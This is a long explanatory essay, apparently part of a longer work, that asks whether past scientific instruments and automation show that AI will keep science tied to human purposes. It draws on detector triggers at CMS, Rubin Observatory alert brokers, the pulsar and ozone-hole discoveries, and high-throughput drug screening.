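# Scientific instruments and automation as a precedent for AI in science

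## The argument from instruments and what it has to show

Scientists rely on instruments for most of what they observe and calculate. They use microscopes and telescopes to see things too small or distant for the eye, thermometers and Geiger counters to measure what the senses register poorly or not at all, and computers to do arithmetic that no person could finish in a lifetime. In recent years they have also used artificial intelligence (AI), first for narrow tasks such as predicting how a protein folds, and now for proposing hypotheses, running analyses and writing papers. People disagree about whether AI is just another instrument. Some argue that science kept serving human ends through every earlier round of machinery and will continue to do so. Others argue that earlier machines left certain work to humans, that this work kept science serving human ends, and that AI may take it over.

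The second view comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper that is hardly about science. The paper argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, even if no AI system ever seizes power. It starts from the observation that these three systems mostly produce what people want, but that nothing guarantees this.

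People keep such systems responsive in two ways. Explicit influence works through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or donating to a cause. Implicit influence exists because a system cannot run without people's work and thought. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation, even where nobody votes. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

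Culture is the case nearest to science. They argue that ideas and customs have always needed human hosts, so a custom that ruined its practitioners tended to die out with them. The printing press changed how culture spread and the video camera changed how people made it, but they write that earlier technologies "always remained tools that mediated human cultural participation". AI could break this pattern because it could replace human thought in all its cultural roles. They contrast AI with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but still required a person to understand which sums were worth doing and what to do with the answers. AI systems increasingly do both the arithmetic and the reasoning about when and how to apply it.

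The paper mentions research only in passing, alongside law, as a field where one could make an analogous argument. In science, explicit influence would be a funder choosing between two proposals or an ethics board refusing to approve a study. Implicit influence would come from the need for researchers, since a project that interests nobody and helps nobody will have trouble finding people willing to spend several years on it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) have since supplied part of the argument in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They hold that a society that can act on the world without understanding it cannot recognise its own mistakes and gradually hands control to the systems it relies on.

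Losing implicit influence may not mean losing influence altogether. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay on the paper, grants that AI may come to produce most of what people read and watch, but argues that people will still decide what is in demand if they still own most of the wealth. By the same reasoning, a foundation could steer research in which no human took part by choosing which projects to fund.

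### The sceptic's reply

Sceptics have a shorter answer, which is that all this has happened before. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Instruments and other machines already stand between scientists and most of what they study.
2. Science has stayed tied to human purposes all the same.
3. AI resembles those machines in the respects that matter to the tie.
4. Therefore AI will not cut the tie either.

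This argument from instruments is a reconstruction. None of the writers who supply its parts puts them all together, and some would reject the conclusion.

The best source for the first two premises is Boesch's *More-than-human science* (2025), an essay by a philosopher who thinks that people have never really done science alone. His examples range from rulers and beakers to oscilloscopes and computers. Human mathematicians, including Katherine Johnson, did the calculations for the first American space flights, but computers did most of the calculations for the lunar missions less than ten years later. Physicists needed simulations to find the Higgs boson, both to know what to look for and to sort the collision data. Boesch writes that at this stage "we humans still call the shots".

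Boesch is no sceptic, though. He describes a complete takeover of science by computers as "yet another step in a centuries-long trend", and the trend he has in mind is the movement of people away from the centre. So the same history supports two forecasts. A sceptic counts the times that the tie held, while Boesch looks at the direction of travel. Counting is weaker evidence if each machine took over a bit more than the last, because then the earlier cases are not repeated trials of the same thing. (Boesch does expect something to survive. As Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, summarises him, human curiosity is ineradicable, and people would go on with a science of their own alongside the machines'.)

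The third premise has some support among philosophers who study computing. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss held that computer simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems", a claim that Humphreys (2008) quotes and disputes in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, takes a similar view of neural networks, the trained systems behind most current AI. Ortmann argues that scientists may rely on AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, even though they often cannot understand its inner workings, provided that trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and shown it to be reliable. Heidari and Mohseni reject the conclusion but put the sceptic's case more bluntly than its supporters do: few physicists can derive the results on which their instruments rely, few researchers work out by hand what their statistical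 software computes, and science has coped with the loss.

Most of this concerns whether scientists may believe the output of a machine whose workings they cannot inspect. Whether science continues to serve people is a separate question, because even if a program were as reliable as a thermometer, using it could leave no person choosing what to measure.

Evidence about how researchers use AI today is mixed. According to *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), AI works in most fields mainly as a toolkit, which researchers combine with their knowledge of the subject. This supports the sceptic's view, but the paper takes the point from a 2023 OECD report, which is old for this technology. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI differs from earlier instruments. Those instruments extended perception or sped up computation,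 whereas current AI systems are beginning to propose models, criticise them and revise assumptions that the data contradict. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) comes to the related conclusion that it is getting harder to distinguish between a tool, a collaborator and a discoverer.

### What it means for science to be tied to human purposes

Premise 2 is easy to believe but easy to misread. Science is tied to human purposes to the extent that what people want affects which questions get studied, what passes for an answer, and what happens to the results. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" in much this way, to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, leaving aside whether the system is ethical or just.

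A science tied to human purposes need not be true, understood or beneficial. Ptolemy's apparatus for computing planetary orbits, which Humphreys mentions as a method that philosophers still find interesting, wrongly put a stationary Earth at the centre, but astronomers got serviceable predictions out of it for well over a thousand years. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works. They used it because patients did not want to feel pain during surgery. Nuclear weapons, one of the examples in the essay *On the automation of Science*, came out of research that governments wanted badly and directed closely, and they threaten everybody.

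Findings can also be true without being connected to anyone's purposes, and this is the case that matters for AI. Boesch imagines AI taking up scientific interests that human researchers have no incentive or wish to pursue. This is why Heidari and Mohseni can assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers and still have reason to worry.

If a handful of governments and companies chose every question, science would still serve human purposes, but not most people's. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats this kind of concentration of power as much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. Even if the argument from instruments is sound, it does not rule this out.

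### Five human roles

Whether premise 3 is true depends on which respects are "the respects that matter", and that depends on why the tie held in the first place. To see why it held, it helps to look at how much people still do when they use even a very good instrument. Suppose a town sends a surveyor with a Geiger counter to find out whether a disused factory site is safe to build on. The counter clicks when radiation sets it off, and people do everything else needed to answer the town's question.

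Somebody *chose the question* by deciding that this site mattered and that radiation was the thing to look for. Carter writes that, until now, scientists still determined which questions were worth studying, even as data sets grew and methods became opaque. Somebody also *set the standard of success* by deciding what level counts as safe and how sure the surveyor has to be. Heidari and Mohseni note that such choices can carry value judgements, for instance about how much evidence is enough when an error would have serious consequences. An existing research programme might shift both roles towards machines. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) propose translating curiosity, surprise, interest and understanding into objectives that a computer can calculate and that are not modelled on human beings.

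Somebody *vouched for the method's reliability* by testing the counter against a source of known strength, and will be accountable if the readings turn out wrong. Philosophers disagree about what this role demands when the method is an AI system. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from a widely accepted view that scientists who depend on work they cannot check themselves need to trust one another, and that such trust is possible only between agents who are accountable for what they do. An AI system is not such an agent. Ortmann replies that reliability is enough, but he too wants trustworthy researchers to have done the testing, so even his less demanding position requires people to vouch for the method.

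Somebody *interpreted the result*, working out what the clicks imply about the soil and what that means for the families who would live on it. Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to keep the final judgement on interpretation, since a community that takes its interpretations from AI has only testimony, however accurate, and no understanding of its own. Finally, somebody *supplied labour that the research could not do without* by walking the site. If every qualified surveyor had refused, the town would have had no survey, and this ability to stop the work by refusing is the simplest form of implicit influence. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) puts this last role in doubt by raising the question of what human scientists are for once their mental work is no longer the main bottleneck.

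If the tie held because people filled these roles, past instruments are evidence about AI only to the extent that AI leaves people in them. Heidari and Mohseni reject the comparison on roughly this ground. They say that earlier tools automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can perform the whole cycle, including the checks people would otherwise use to catch its errors. A sceptic could answer that science does not need people in all five roles, and that it might be enough for them to keep firm control over which questions to pursue. That may be right, but it is a different argument from the one about telescopes and Geiger counters, because people filled the other roles in those cases too.

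### Hybrid science, automated science and opacity

Humphreys distinguished a *hybrid scenario*, in which people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, from an *automated scenario*, in which machines carry out all of it. He thought the automated scenario was more philosophically interesting, but confined his paper to the hybrid one, which he expected to last for the near term. In 2008, when the computational methods he was discussing were mostly simulations, he already believed that they "push humans away from the centre" of the pursuit of knowledge.

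Every case in the sceptic's history belongs to the hybrid scenario, but that scenario is broad. It includes a chemist using a pocket calculator and, on Humphreys's definition, would also include a laboratory where AI proposed the hypotheses, ran the experiments and interpreted the results while people only maintained the building. We therefore can't infer much about who steers science from the fact that it is still hybrid, and have to examine each role separately.

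Humphreys also introduced the standard philosophical term *epistemically opaque*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, every element of the process that bears on the justification of its result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of those elements, given the kind of creature the person is. Humphreys thinks that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings. Frigg and Reiss do not think this raises a new problem.

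Opacity is relative to a person. A Geiger counter may be opaque to the surveyor and transparent to the engineer who designed it, and the surveyor can still use it to answer the town's question. Heidari and Mohseni argue that most past losses of understanding followed this pattern, because when researchers stopped doing a task themselves, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers and teachers, whom others could still question. With AI there may be no such engineer to ask, and people could then vouch for the method only by testing its results.

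## Telescopes and detectors: how observation is mediated and filtered

Long before AI, scientists used instruments that no engineer could explain to them. When astronomers first used telescopes, nobody could explain how the lenses worked, but the astronomers were right to rely on them. The Geiger counter, a simpler device, helps show why.

### How a physical instrument earns trust

The working part of a Geiger counter is a sealed tube of inert gas with a thin wire down the middle. A power supply holds the wire at several hundred volts above the wall of the tube. When a fast particle from a radioactive atom crosses the gas, it knocks an electron off a gas atom. The electric field pulls the electron towards the wire, and close to the wire the field is so strong that the electron knocks another one loose when it hits an atom. Two electrons free two more, those four free another four, and almost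 at once the tube carries a pulse of current that the electronics can turn into a click. Physicists call this chain reaction a Townsend avalanche.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, calls such devices *physically mediated instruments*. An unbroken physical process connects the thing measured to the reading, so that the first causes the second. If the voltage is high enough, radiation will produce a pulse whatever the surveyor hopes to hear. (Duede draws the distinction in order to argue that a neural network is something else, since no direct causal connection with the world produces its output.)

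A counter is therefore reliable only under conditions in which the chain behind its readings works, and vouching for one largely means knowing those limits. After each pulse, the tube needs roughly a ten-thousandth of a second to recover, and it misses particles that arrive in the meantime. In very intense radiation, some counters never recover between particles and read low, or even zero, near a source that could kill the user.

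People can find an instrument's limits without having a theory of how it works. Duede mentions that scientists long used mercury thermometers because they had observed a correlation between temperature and the expansion of mercury, and that alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. Telescopes were a harder case because early seventeenth-century optics could not account for refraction, the bending of light that lenses depend on, and astronomers did not know how to make their lenses more reliable.

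Galileo improved his telescopes mostly by trial and error. He ground many lenses, kept the few good ones, and covered the outer part of the front lens because it blurred the image. Within months of hearing about the invention in 1609, he had gone from about threefold to about twentyfold magnification. Anyone who doubted the result could read an inscription on a distant building through the telescope, then walk over to check it.

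The first telescope users could not check their view of Jupiter by going there, as they could with a distant building. Martin Horky, who looked through one of Galileo's telescopes in Bologna in April 1610, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked wonders on Earth but deceived people in the sky, where single stars looked double. The objection was reasonable because early lenses did produce spurious images. It became much weaker over the following year, when Kepler saw Jupiter's four moons through another of Galileo's telescopes and Jesuit astronomers in Rome saw them through their own instruments.

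But all of those telescopes used glass lenses, so they might have shared a defect. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that agreement between instruments counts for much more when they depend on different physics. His main example, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), concerns small dark dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. The dots might be real, or the electron beam might produce them. So biologists put the platelets on a metal grid with labelled squares, noted where the dots were in one square, and looked at that square again with a fluorescence microscope, which uses light that the specimen gives off. The dots were in the same places. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated physical processes kept producing the same false pattern. The argument shows only that something is there, so a biologist can accept it without knowing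 what the dots are for.

Bas van Fraassen, who holds that science should commit itself only to what people can observe unaided, objected that microscopists discount the features on which their instruments disagree, and so create some of the agreement themselves. That seems right, but it does not explain why so much agreement remains. A more practical worry is that instruments can seem independent when they are not. From the 1950s onwards, many laboratories saw pouch-like folds in the membranes of bacteria, which they named mesosomes. When biologists later froze bacteria rapidly, without the usual chemicals, the folds mostly disappeared, because the chemicals had been producing them. The early laboratories had agreed because they all prepared their specimens in much the same way. Two neural networks trained on the same data could agree for an equally bad reason.

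So an instrument can be opaque to everyone and still deserve trust, provided people can test it on cases where they know the answer and compare it with something that would fail differently. This helps the sceptic who reasons from instruments to AI. It also explains why the people in these stories had so much to do, since they had to look for moons and seek a second opinion from a rival themselves.

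### Discarding data before anyone sees it

A Geiger counter passes on every pulse it can register, but particle physicists had to become more selective. In the 1950s and 1960s, their laboratories employed teams of scanners, many of them women without physics degrees, to go through photographs of particle tracks and pick out the ones worth measuring. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the ring near Geneva in which physicists collide protons, produces data too quickly for any team of scanners, so machines discard almost all of it before a person could look at it.

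The Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS) is one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors. Bunches of protons cross at its centre 40 million times a second, and each crossing can produce dozens of collisions. Physicists call everything the detector records from one crossing an *event*. According to *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024), the detector has nearly 100 million channels, which makes it impossible to store every event. A system called the *trigger* keeps a few events and discards the rest.

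Suppose that a collision produces a Higgs boson, which decays almost at once into two photons. The photons deposit their energy in the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy. The detector's electronics hold the full record in a temporary buffer and send a coarse summary to the first stage of the trigger, level-1. This stage runs on field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips that are fast enough to keep up with the collisions and that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The chips use the summary to make a rough list of what came out of the collision, which might include two photon-like deposits and a spray of other particles, called a *jet*. They compare the list with several hundred conditions, one of which might require two photon-like deposits above certain energies. If the event meets any condition, the detector sends the full record onwards. Otherwise,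 new data overwrite it.

All this has to happen within 3.8 microseconds, during which about 150 more crossings take place. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), level-1 reduces 40 million events a second to 100,000. A second stage, run in software on a computer farm, reconstructs the remaining events more carefully and sends a few thousand a second to permanent storage, roughly one in ten thousand of the original events.

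Members of the collaboration write the conditions. Groups that study the Higgs boson, the top quark or possible dark-matter particles propose triggers for the signatures they care about, then negotiate shares of the total rate, which is limited. If a signature is common, they may agree to keep only one in every hundred or thousand events that show it. The resulting list, called the trigger menu, records fairly directly what the collaboration wants to know. In terms of the five human roles, people chose the questions and set the standard of success before the run began, and the chips apply their decisions 40 million times a second.

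Automation at this scale removed a chance for unexpected discoveries. Scanners could notice a strange photograph that nobody had told them to look for and show it to a physicist. If the LHC produced a new particle whose traces met none of the conditions, the record would be lost within microseconds. Vami (2026) writes in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, a conference paper on behalf of the collaboration, that "an event rejected online can never be recovered." Physicists do keep a small random sample of events regardless of content, called *zero bias* data. The sample shows them what ordinary rejected events look like, but it is so small that it is unlikely to contain a rare one.

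ATLAS, the LHC's other general-purpose detector, has a separate trigger, which guards against faults specific to CMS. It guards less well against blind spots the two experiments share, because physicists trained in the same theories wrote the selection criteria for both triggers.

### Sorting the changes in the night sky

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has a similar problem but more time to solve it. Its telescope photographs a new patch of sky about every 40 seconds, and software subtracts an older picture of the same patch, called a template. Anything left over has moved, brightened, faded or newly appeared. The software sends a public alert for each change within about two minutes of the exposure.

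Rubin Observatory issued its first 800,000 public alerts on the night of 24 February 2026 and expects eventually to reach seven million a night. *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026) gives a higher figure of up to ten million, ten to twenty times the output of current surveys. The number depends partly on how much of the sky has templates, the earlier images that the software must subtract from new ones to find changes. Marshall (2026), the observatory's deputy director of operations, expected in the talk *Rubin Observatory on the Eve of the LSST* that new templates would raise the volume tenfold from May and that the full volume would arrive only in 2027. The ten-year survey began at the end of June, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026).

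Astronomers receive this stream through seven official *brokers*, software services that sort the alerts and pass them on. The brokers work in different ways, as two examples in *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026) show. ALeRCE runs a classifier on small cut-out images to put each alert into one of five classes: active galactic nuclei (the bright centres of some galaxies), variable stars, supernovae, asteroids and "bogus". Lasair compares each alert's position with existing catalogues and infers what the object is from what astronomers have already found there.

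A trial run in February shows how much people still control the sorting of alerts. *GOATS* (Soraisam, Avner and colleagues, 2026) describes software for following up alerts with other telescopes, which the team tested on two nights just before the public launch. Rubin generated about one million alerts on the first night and about two million on the second. The team ran two filters on a broker called ANTARES. One looked for objects that had flared up within the past 30 days, and the other for objects that were turning bluer. Both required, among other things, a score above 0.9 on a scale that rates whether a detection is real or an artefact. Soraisam almost certainly wrote the rules, since both filters have that surname in their file names.

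The alerts that passed went to a channel on Slack, a messaging service, where team members looked at each one and considered whether the object was bright enough and which telescopes could see it. Of about three million alerts, they followed up 18, which came from 16 objects. They obtained spectra (light split by wavelength) for seven and identified several as supernovae.

The people were also the slowest part of the system. The team triggered the first observation on the large Gemini telescope 21 minutes after the alert, mainly because they were still weighing other candidates. They estimate it would otherwise have taken eight minutes. The delay did not matter for this supernova, but some events fade quickly, so there is a case for removing people from the process. Soraisam and colleagues suggest adding an AI agent that would recommend how to observe each target and might later coordinate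 the whole process. *RevolIACT* (2026) goes further and proposes an array of gamma-ray telescopes with a central agent that would take alerts from the brokers, rank them by scientific interest and chance of detection, and assign them to telescopes "without waiting for a human decision".

Ranking by scientific interest is close to choosing the question, but whether the agent would be doing that depends on where the ranking came from. If astronomers wrote down that a possible neutron-star merger outranks an ordinary supernova, the agent would be applying a menu, much as the chips at CMS do. If it had learned from examples what counts as interesting, nobody would have written down its priorities, and astronomers might discover them only by looking at what the telescopes had observed.

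Filtering mistakes are easier to correct at Rubin than at the LHC, because the alerts are public, the observatory keeps its images, and different people can apply different filters to the same stream. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) used alerts from eleven nights in July and October, received through another broker, Fink, and linked them to find asteroids, the kind of moving object that Soraisam's filters were meant to remove. An astronomer who disagrees with the existing filters can write a new one and run it on old data, but nobody can go back and point another telescope at something that has already faded.

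### Two discoveries on the edge of a filter

The discovery of pulsars is a favourite example of people noticing what machines miss. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a graduate student at Cambridge, was running a radio telescope she had helped to build. The telescope was designed to find quasars, distant and very bright objects whose radio signals twinkle as they pass through the thin gas blowing out from the Sun. Pen recorders drew the signals on about 30 metres of paper a day, and she analysed the charts by eye.

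In an after-dinner speech in December 1976, Bell Burnell recalled that the group had decided not to use a computer at first, because they did not yet know how their telescope behaved and because it was easier for a person to recognise different kinds of signal than to program a computer to do it. After some weeks she could tell a twinkling source from radio interference at a glance. She then noticed a bit of what she called "scruff" that looked like neither, and remembered having seen it before, from the same part of the sky.

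A faster recording in November showed pulses about one and a third seconds apart. Antony Hewish, her supervisor, thought at first that they must be man-made. But the source reappeared in step with the stars rather than the 24-hour day that human activity follows, and colleagues detected it with a different telescope and receiver, which ruled out a fault in the first. The source turned out to be a rapidly spinning neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star.

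A computer program written in 1967 to count quasars and filter out interference might well have rejected the scruff. But the case is weaker evidence against automation than people sometimes suppose, because astronomers have since used computers to find thousands of pulsars, most of them far too faint for anyone to spot on a chart. Bell Burnell's eye mattered when no one yet knew there was anything to search for. It also mattered that the earlier paper charts had been kept, so she could go back to them and find the same mark.

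In the popular account of the Antarctic ozone hole's discovery, a NASA satellite flew over the hole for years, but programmers had set the software to discard unusually low readings, so nobody knew about the hole until British scientists found it from the ground with an old-fashioned instrument.

The part about the British scientists is true. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* in May 1985 that October ozone levels above their station at Halley had fallen from around 300 Dobson units, the usual measure of the ozone overhead, to around 200. They used a Dobson spectrophotometer, a 1920s design that compares sunlight at wavelengths ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at wavelengths it absorbs weakly. Shanklin later recalled that he first plotted the figures for an open day, expecting to show visitors that ozone had not changed.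 Farman also had doubts, and wanted confirmation from a new instrument before he would publish.

The part about NASA is mostly wrong. As Richard McPeters and Pawan Bhartia, who worked on the satellite data, later told it, the software marked readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect, since nobody had ever measured so little ozone, but it did not delete them. In 1984 the team noticed many marked readings over Antarctica from the previous October. They compared them with readings from an independent instrument at the American station at the South Pole, as Hacking would have advised. The station had mistakenly reported values of around 300 units, which suggested that the satellite was at fault. The team later submitted a summary of its findings for a conference in August 1985, but Farman's paper appeared first. Because NASA had kept the marked readings, its scientists could soon use them to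 map the hole, which covered most of the continent.

So the filter delayed the discovery, partly because people had built an expectation into it. A mistaken cross-check, unrelated to automation, also contributed to the delay. The error was corrected because the low readings still existed and another group, using a different instrument, did not depend on NASA's threshold.

Both cases fit the sceptic's claim that science can absorb automatic filtering and remain under human control, but in both, people could go back to the data. Physicists at the LHC cannot recover events that the trigger has dropped, which is one reason they began to look for a filter that did not depend on knowing what to expect.

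### Triggers that match no written rule

CMS now runs two such filters inside level-1, called AXOL1TL and CICADA. Both look for anomalies, events that differ from the usual collisions, and neither contains a description of any particle. Each uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Physicists train the network on zero bias data, nearly all of which consist of ordinary collisions that existing theory covers. The network therefore learns to rebuild ordinary events well, but not strange ones.

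The size of the error can then measure how unusual an event is. Suppose that the numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on describe an event (for example, the momentum of its most energetic jet or the direction of a muon) and that *x*₁′, *x*₂′ and so on are the network's reconstructions of them. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences, Σ(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′)². The trigger keeps the event if the score is above a chosen threshold.

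*Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026) reports that earlier versions of AXOL1TL took the score from the output of the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the data, and that CMS switched to the rebuilding error with the fifth version in 2025. AXOL1TL works on the list of objects that the trigger has already put together, while CICADA starts from the raw pattern of energy in the calorimeter. CICADA's full autoencoder is too large to run in the time available, so physicists trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's score.

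Vami writes that in 2024 the two filters selected more than four billion events for permanent storage, and that events no other trigger would have kept took up less than one per cent of the level-1 rate. Two well-known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, stand out clearly among the muon pairs in the AXOL1TL events, and the filter favours the rarer and more energetic Z. Vami concludes that an algorithm with no model of new physics concentrates on exactly the events that a physicist would find interesting.

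That is encouraging but a bit strong. Physicists discovered the J/ψ in 1974 and the Z in 1983, so their presence shows that the filter picks out rare things people already know about. CMS has also used simulated signals from several theories of new physics to compare AXOL1TL with a conventional trigger that adds up the momentum of the jets, but people had to think of those theories first. It is hard to see how anyone could test the filter directly on signals nobody has imagined, and CMS has not yet searched the data the filters collected for signatures that conventional triggers cannot select.

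Results from stored data give some idea of what such a search might look like. CMS applied five anomaly-detection methods to collisions from 2016 to 2018 that had already passed conventional triggers, looking for an unexpected bump in the masses of pairs of jets. None found an excess above three standard deviations, the level physicists usually take seriously, though they require five before claiming a discovery. The methods were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than one designed for a particular signal.

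To test whether such a method could find something real, the physicists hid the labels from it, and it rediscovered the top quark. They then scrambled the inputs one at a time to see which ones the anomaly score depended on. This led them to an object with a mass of about 173 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) that contained a bottom quark and had three prongs, which describes a top quark well. The method only flags anomalies, and people at CMS still work out what they are.

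With AXOL1TL, the standard of success has in one sense moved from a trigger menu written by people to the network itself. No one at CMS could list beforehand the kinds of event it will keep. The immediate explanation for keeping a given event is that the network reconstructed it poorly, which is much less informative than "because it had two energetic photons".

People did decide nearly everything that produced it, though. They chose ordinary collisions as the baseline, picked the numbers that describe an event, defined the score and later changed the definition, and set how much of the trigger's capacity to use. They also made corrections where the score for how unusual an event was did not match their idea of what was interesting. One of the five methods for stored data would have flagged very heavy events simply because they are rare, so the physicists added a second network that adjusts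 the threshold according to mass.

Physicists still set the standard, but they apply it indirectly, by specifying how to find strange events without specifying which events those are. A sceptic can reasonably count this as another case where the tie held, especially as physicists also chose the question (whether current theory leaves anything out) and interpret the results. The tie is still weaker than Galileo's, because he could test his telescope on a building and then walk over to it, whereas physicists can never look at the strange events that AXOL1TL failed to keep.

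The filters automate half of what Bell Burnell did on paper. She noticed a mark that fitted neither of her categories, which is roughly what an autoencoder measures, and she remembered that it had come from the same place before. AXOL1TL and CICADA score each event on its own, so whoever analyses the stored data has to notice that forty unusual events from different months are unusual in the same way. So far, physicists design those analyses.

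The next step may be a trigger that adjusts itself in real time as conditions in the collider change. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) proposes one that uses an autoencoder about as large as those CMS and ATLAS already run. Physicists could still set its targets, such as how many events to keep and how to divide them between familiar and unusual signatures, but they would no longer choose each threshold themselves. To find out why the trigger had dropped a certain kind of event on a certain day, they would need a record of every adjustment it had made.

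## High-throughput screening: automated testing against a chosen target

Drug companies also use machines to search through more material than people could examine. They have a more definite goal than the physicists at CMS, which is to find a drug that makes patients well, but no robot can test a million chemicals for that. The robots usually test whether a chemical sticks to a particular protein or stops it working, and the company hopes that this will predict what happens in patients. Companies began to adopt this automated search, called *high-throughput screening*, on a large scale in the early 1990s, so the record is now long enough to ask whether it was worth the money.

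### How a screen works

A team starts by choosing a disease and a *target*, a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that it hopes to affect. In *Inhibition of pathogenic tau signaling via blocking of the phosphatase-activating domain* (2026), the target was tau, a protein that forms tangles in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers wanted a chemical that would block a short stretch of tau that can set off harmful signals in nerve cells.

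The team then needs an *assay*, a test that turns the chemical event into something a machine can read. The tau assay used an antibody that binds to the chosen stretch of tau, and two kinds of tiny beads, one attached to tau and the other to the antibody. A laser makes the first kind of bead release a short-lived, reactive form of oxygen. If the antibody is bound to tau, a bead of the second kind is close enough for the oxygen to reach it and make it glow. A chemical that gets between tau and the antibody separates the beads and dims the light.

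Biologists had to learn to design assays for robots. In an abstract for a 1996 conference on laboratory automation, published in *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*, one contributor called ordinary assays crude and laborious, and explained that their inventors had wanted to understand one protein and had not worried much about speed or the cost of ingredients. Speed had come to matter because chemists had recently learned to make new compounds so quickly that testing had become the slow step.

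Robots now do most of the testing. They put a tiny amount of each compound in the company's collection, or *library*, into its own well on a plastic plate, add the other ingredients and carry the plate to a reader. The plates originally had 96 wells, but many now have 1,536, so a million compounds fit on roughly 700 plates with room for controls. In the late 1980s, according to *Team building and leadership in the successful implementation of automation*, a typical company took a year or more to test about 75,000 compounds per screen. *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery* puts the libraries of most large companies that use the method at between half a million and four million compounds.

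Before running the library, the team checks that the assay can distinguish a compound that works from one that does not. It fills some wells with a positive control, which is known to have the effect, and others with a negative control, which is known to lack it. It then calculates a score called Z′ (pronounced "Z-prime"):

Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the average readings for the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are their standard deviations, which measure how widely the readings scatter. If the positive controls average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the negative controls average 20 with a standard deviation of 3, then Z′ = 1 − 3(5 + 3)/|100 − 20| = 1 − 24/80 = 0.70. Three standard deviations below the positive average is 85, and three above the negative average is 29. The gap between them is 56 units, or 70 per cent of the distance between the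 averages.

A perfect assay would have a Z′ of 1. *High-throughput assays to identify archaea-targeting nitrification inhibitors* gives the usual advice to aim for at least 0.5 and never to screen with a score below zero, where the two sets of control readings overlap. Z′ depends only on the controls, so an assay could score 0.9 even if its target protein has nothing to do with the disease.

Once the robots have tested the library, software compares each well with the rest of its plate and labels a compound a *hit* if its reading passes a threshold. If the threshold is three standard deviations from the average and the readings follow a bell curve, about 1,350 out of a million inactive compounds will pass it by chance. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more active compounds.

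People have to check the hits again because, when inactive compounds far outnumber active ones, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false hits than real ones. Suppose a library contains one million compounds, of which 500 act on the target. The assay detects 80 per cent of those, or 400, but it also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the 999,500 inactive compounds, or about 5,000. The software therefore reports about 5,400 hits, of which only about 7 per cent are real.

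The team could retest all 5,400 hits. If a second assay detected 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly passed 5 per cent of the others, about 360 real and 250 false hits would remain, so a hit picked at random would more likely than not be real. This assumes that the two assays make unrelated mistakes. If a compound passed the first test because it absorbs the light that the reader measures, repeating the same test will produce the same false hit. The second assay therefore has to work differently, like the second microscope in Hacking's example.

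### Chemicals that fool the assay

Many false hits result from the properties of the compounds themselves rather than from chance. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity*, write that most of the hits from a screen are typically compounds that produce a signal but have no prospect of becoming useful drugs. Some compounds clump together in water, and proteins stick to the clumps and stop working. Clotrimazole, a common antifungal, can inhibit three unrelated enzymes this way, though a little detergent breaks up the clumps. Other compounds react with almost any protein, carry traces of metal from their manufacture or generate hydrogen peroxide. Chemists call the worst families PAINS, for "pan-assay interference compounds", because they interfere with so many kinds of test.

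Interference can even make an inhibitor look like an activator. Biologists often give cells the gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, and arrange for the cells to produce it whenever a certain biological pathway is active. *Profile of the GSK Published Protein Kinase Inhibitor Set* explains that some compounds that block luciferase brighten the light instead of dimming it, because they stabilise the enzyme. Cells normally break luciferase down, so the stabilised enzyme builds up and the compound appears to have switched the pathway on.

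Chemists look for such compounds with *counter-screens*, tests in which only interference should produce an effect. The tau researchers used a kit that detects compounds that soak up the reactive oxygen or the light. They also joined the beads with a short peptide to detect compounds that disrupt the attachment. They then tested the remaining compounds with a different antibody to tau, and gave low priority to any that blocked both antibodies, since these were probably not acting on the chosen stretch.

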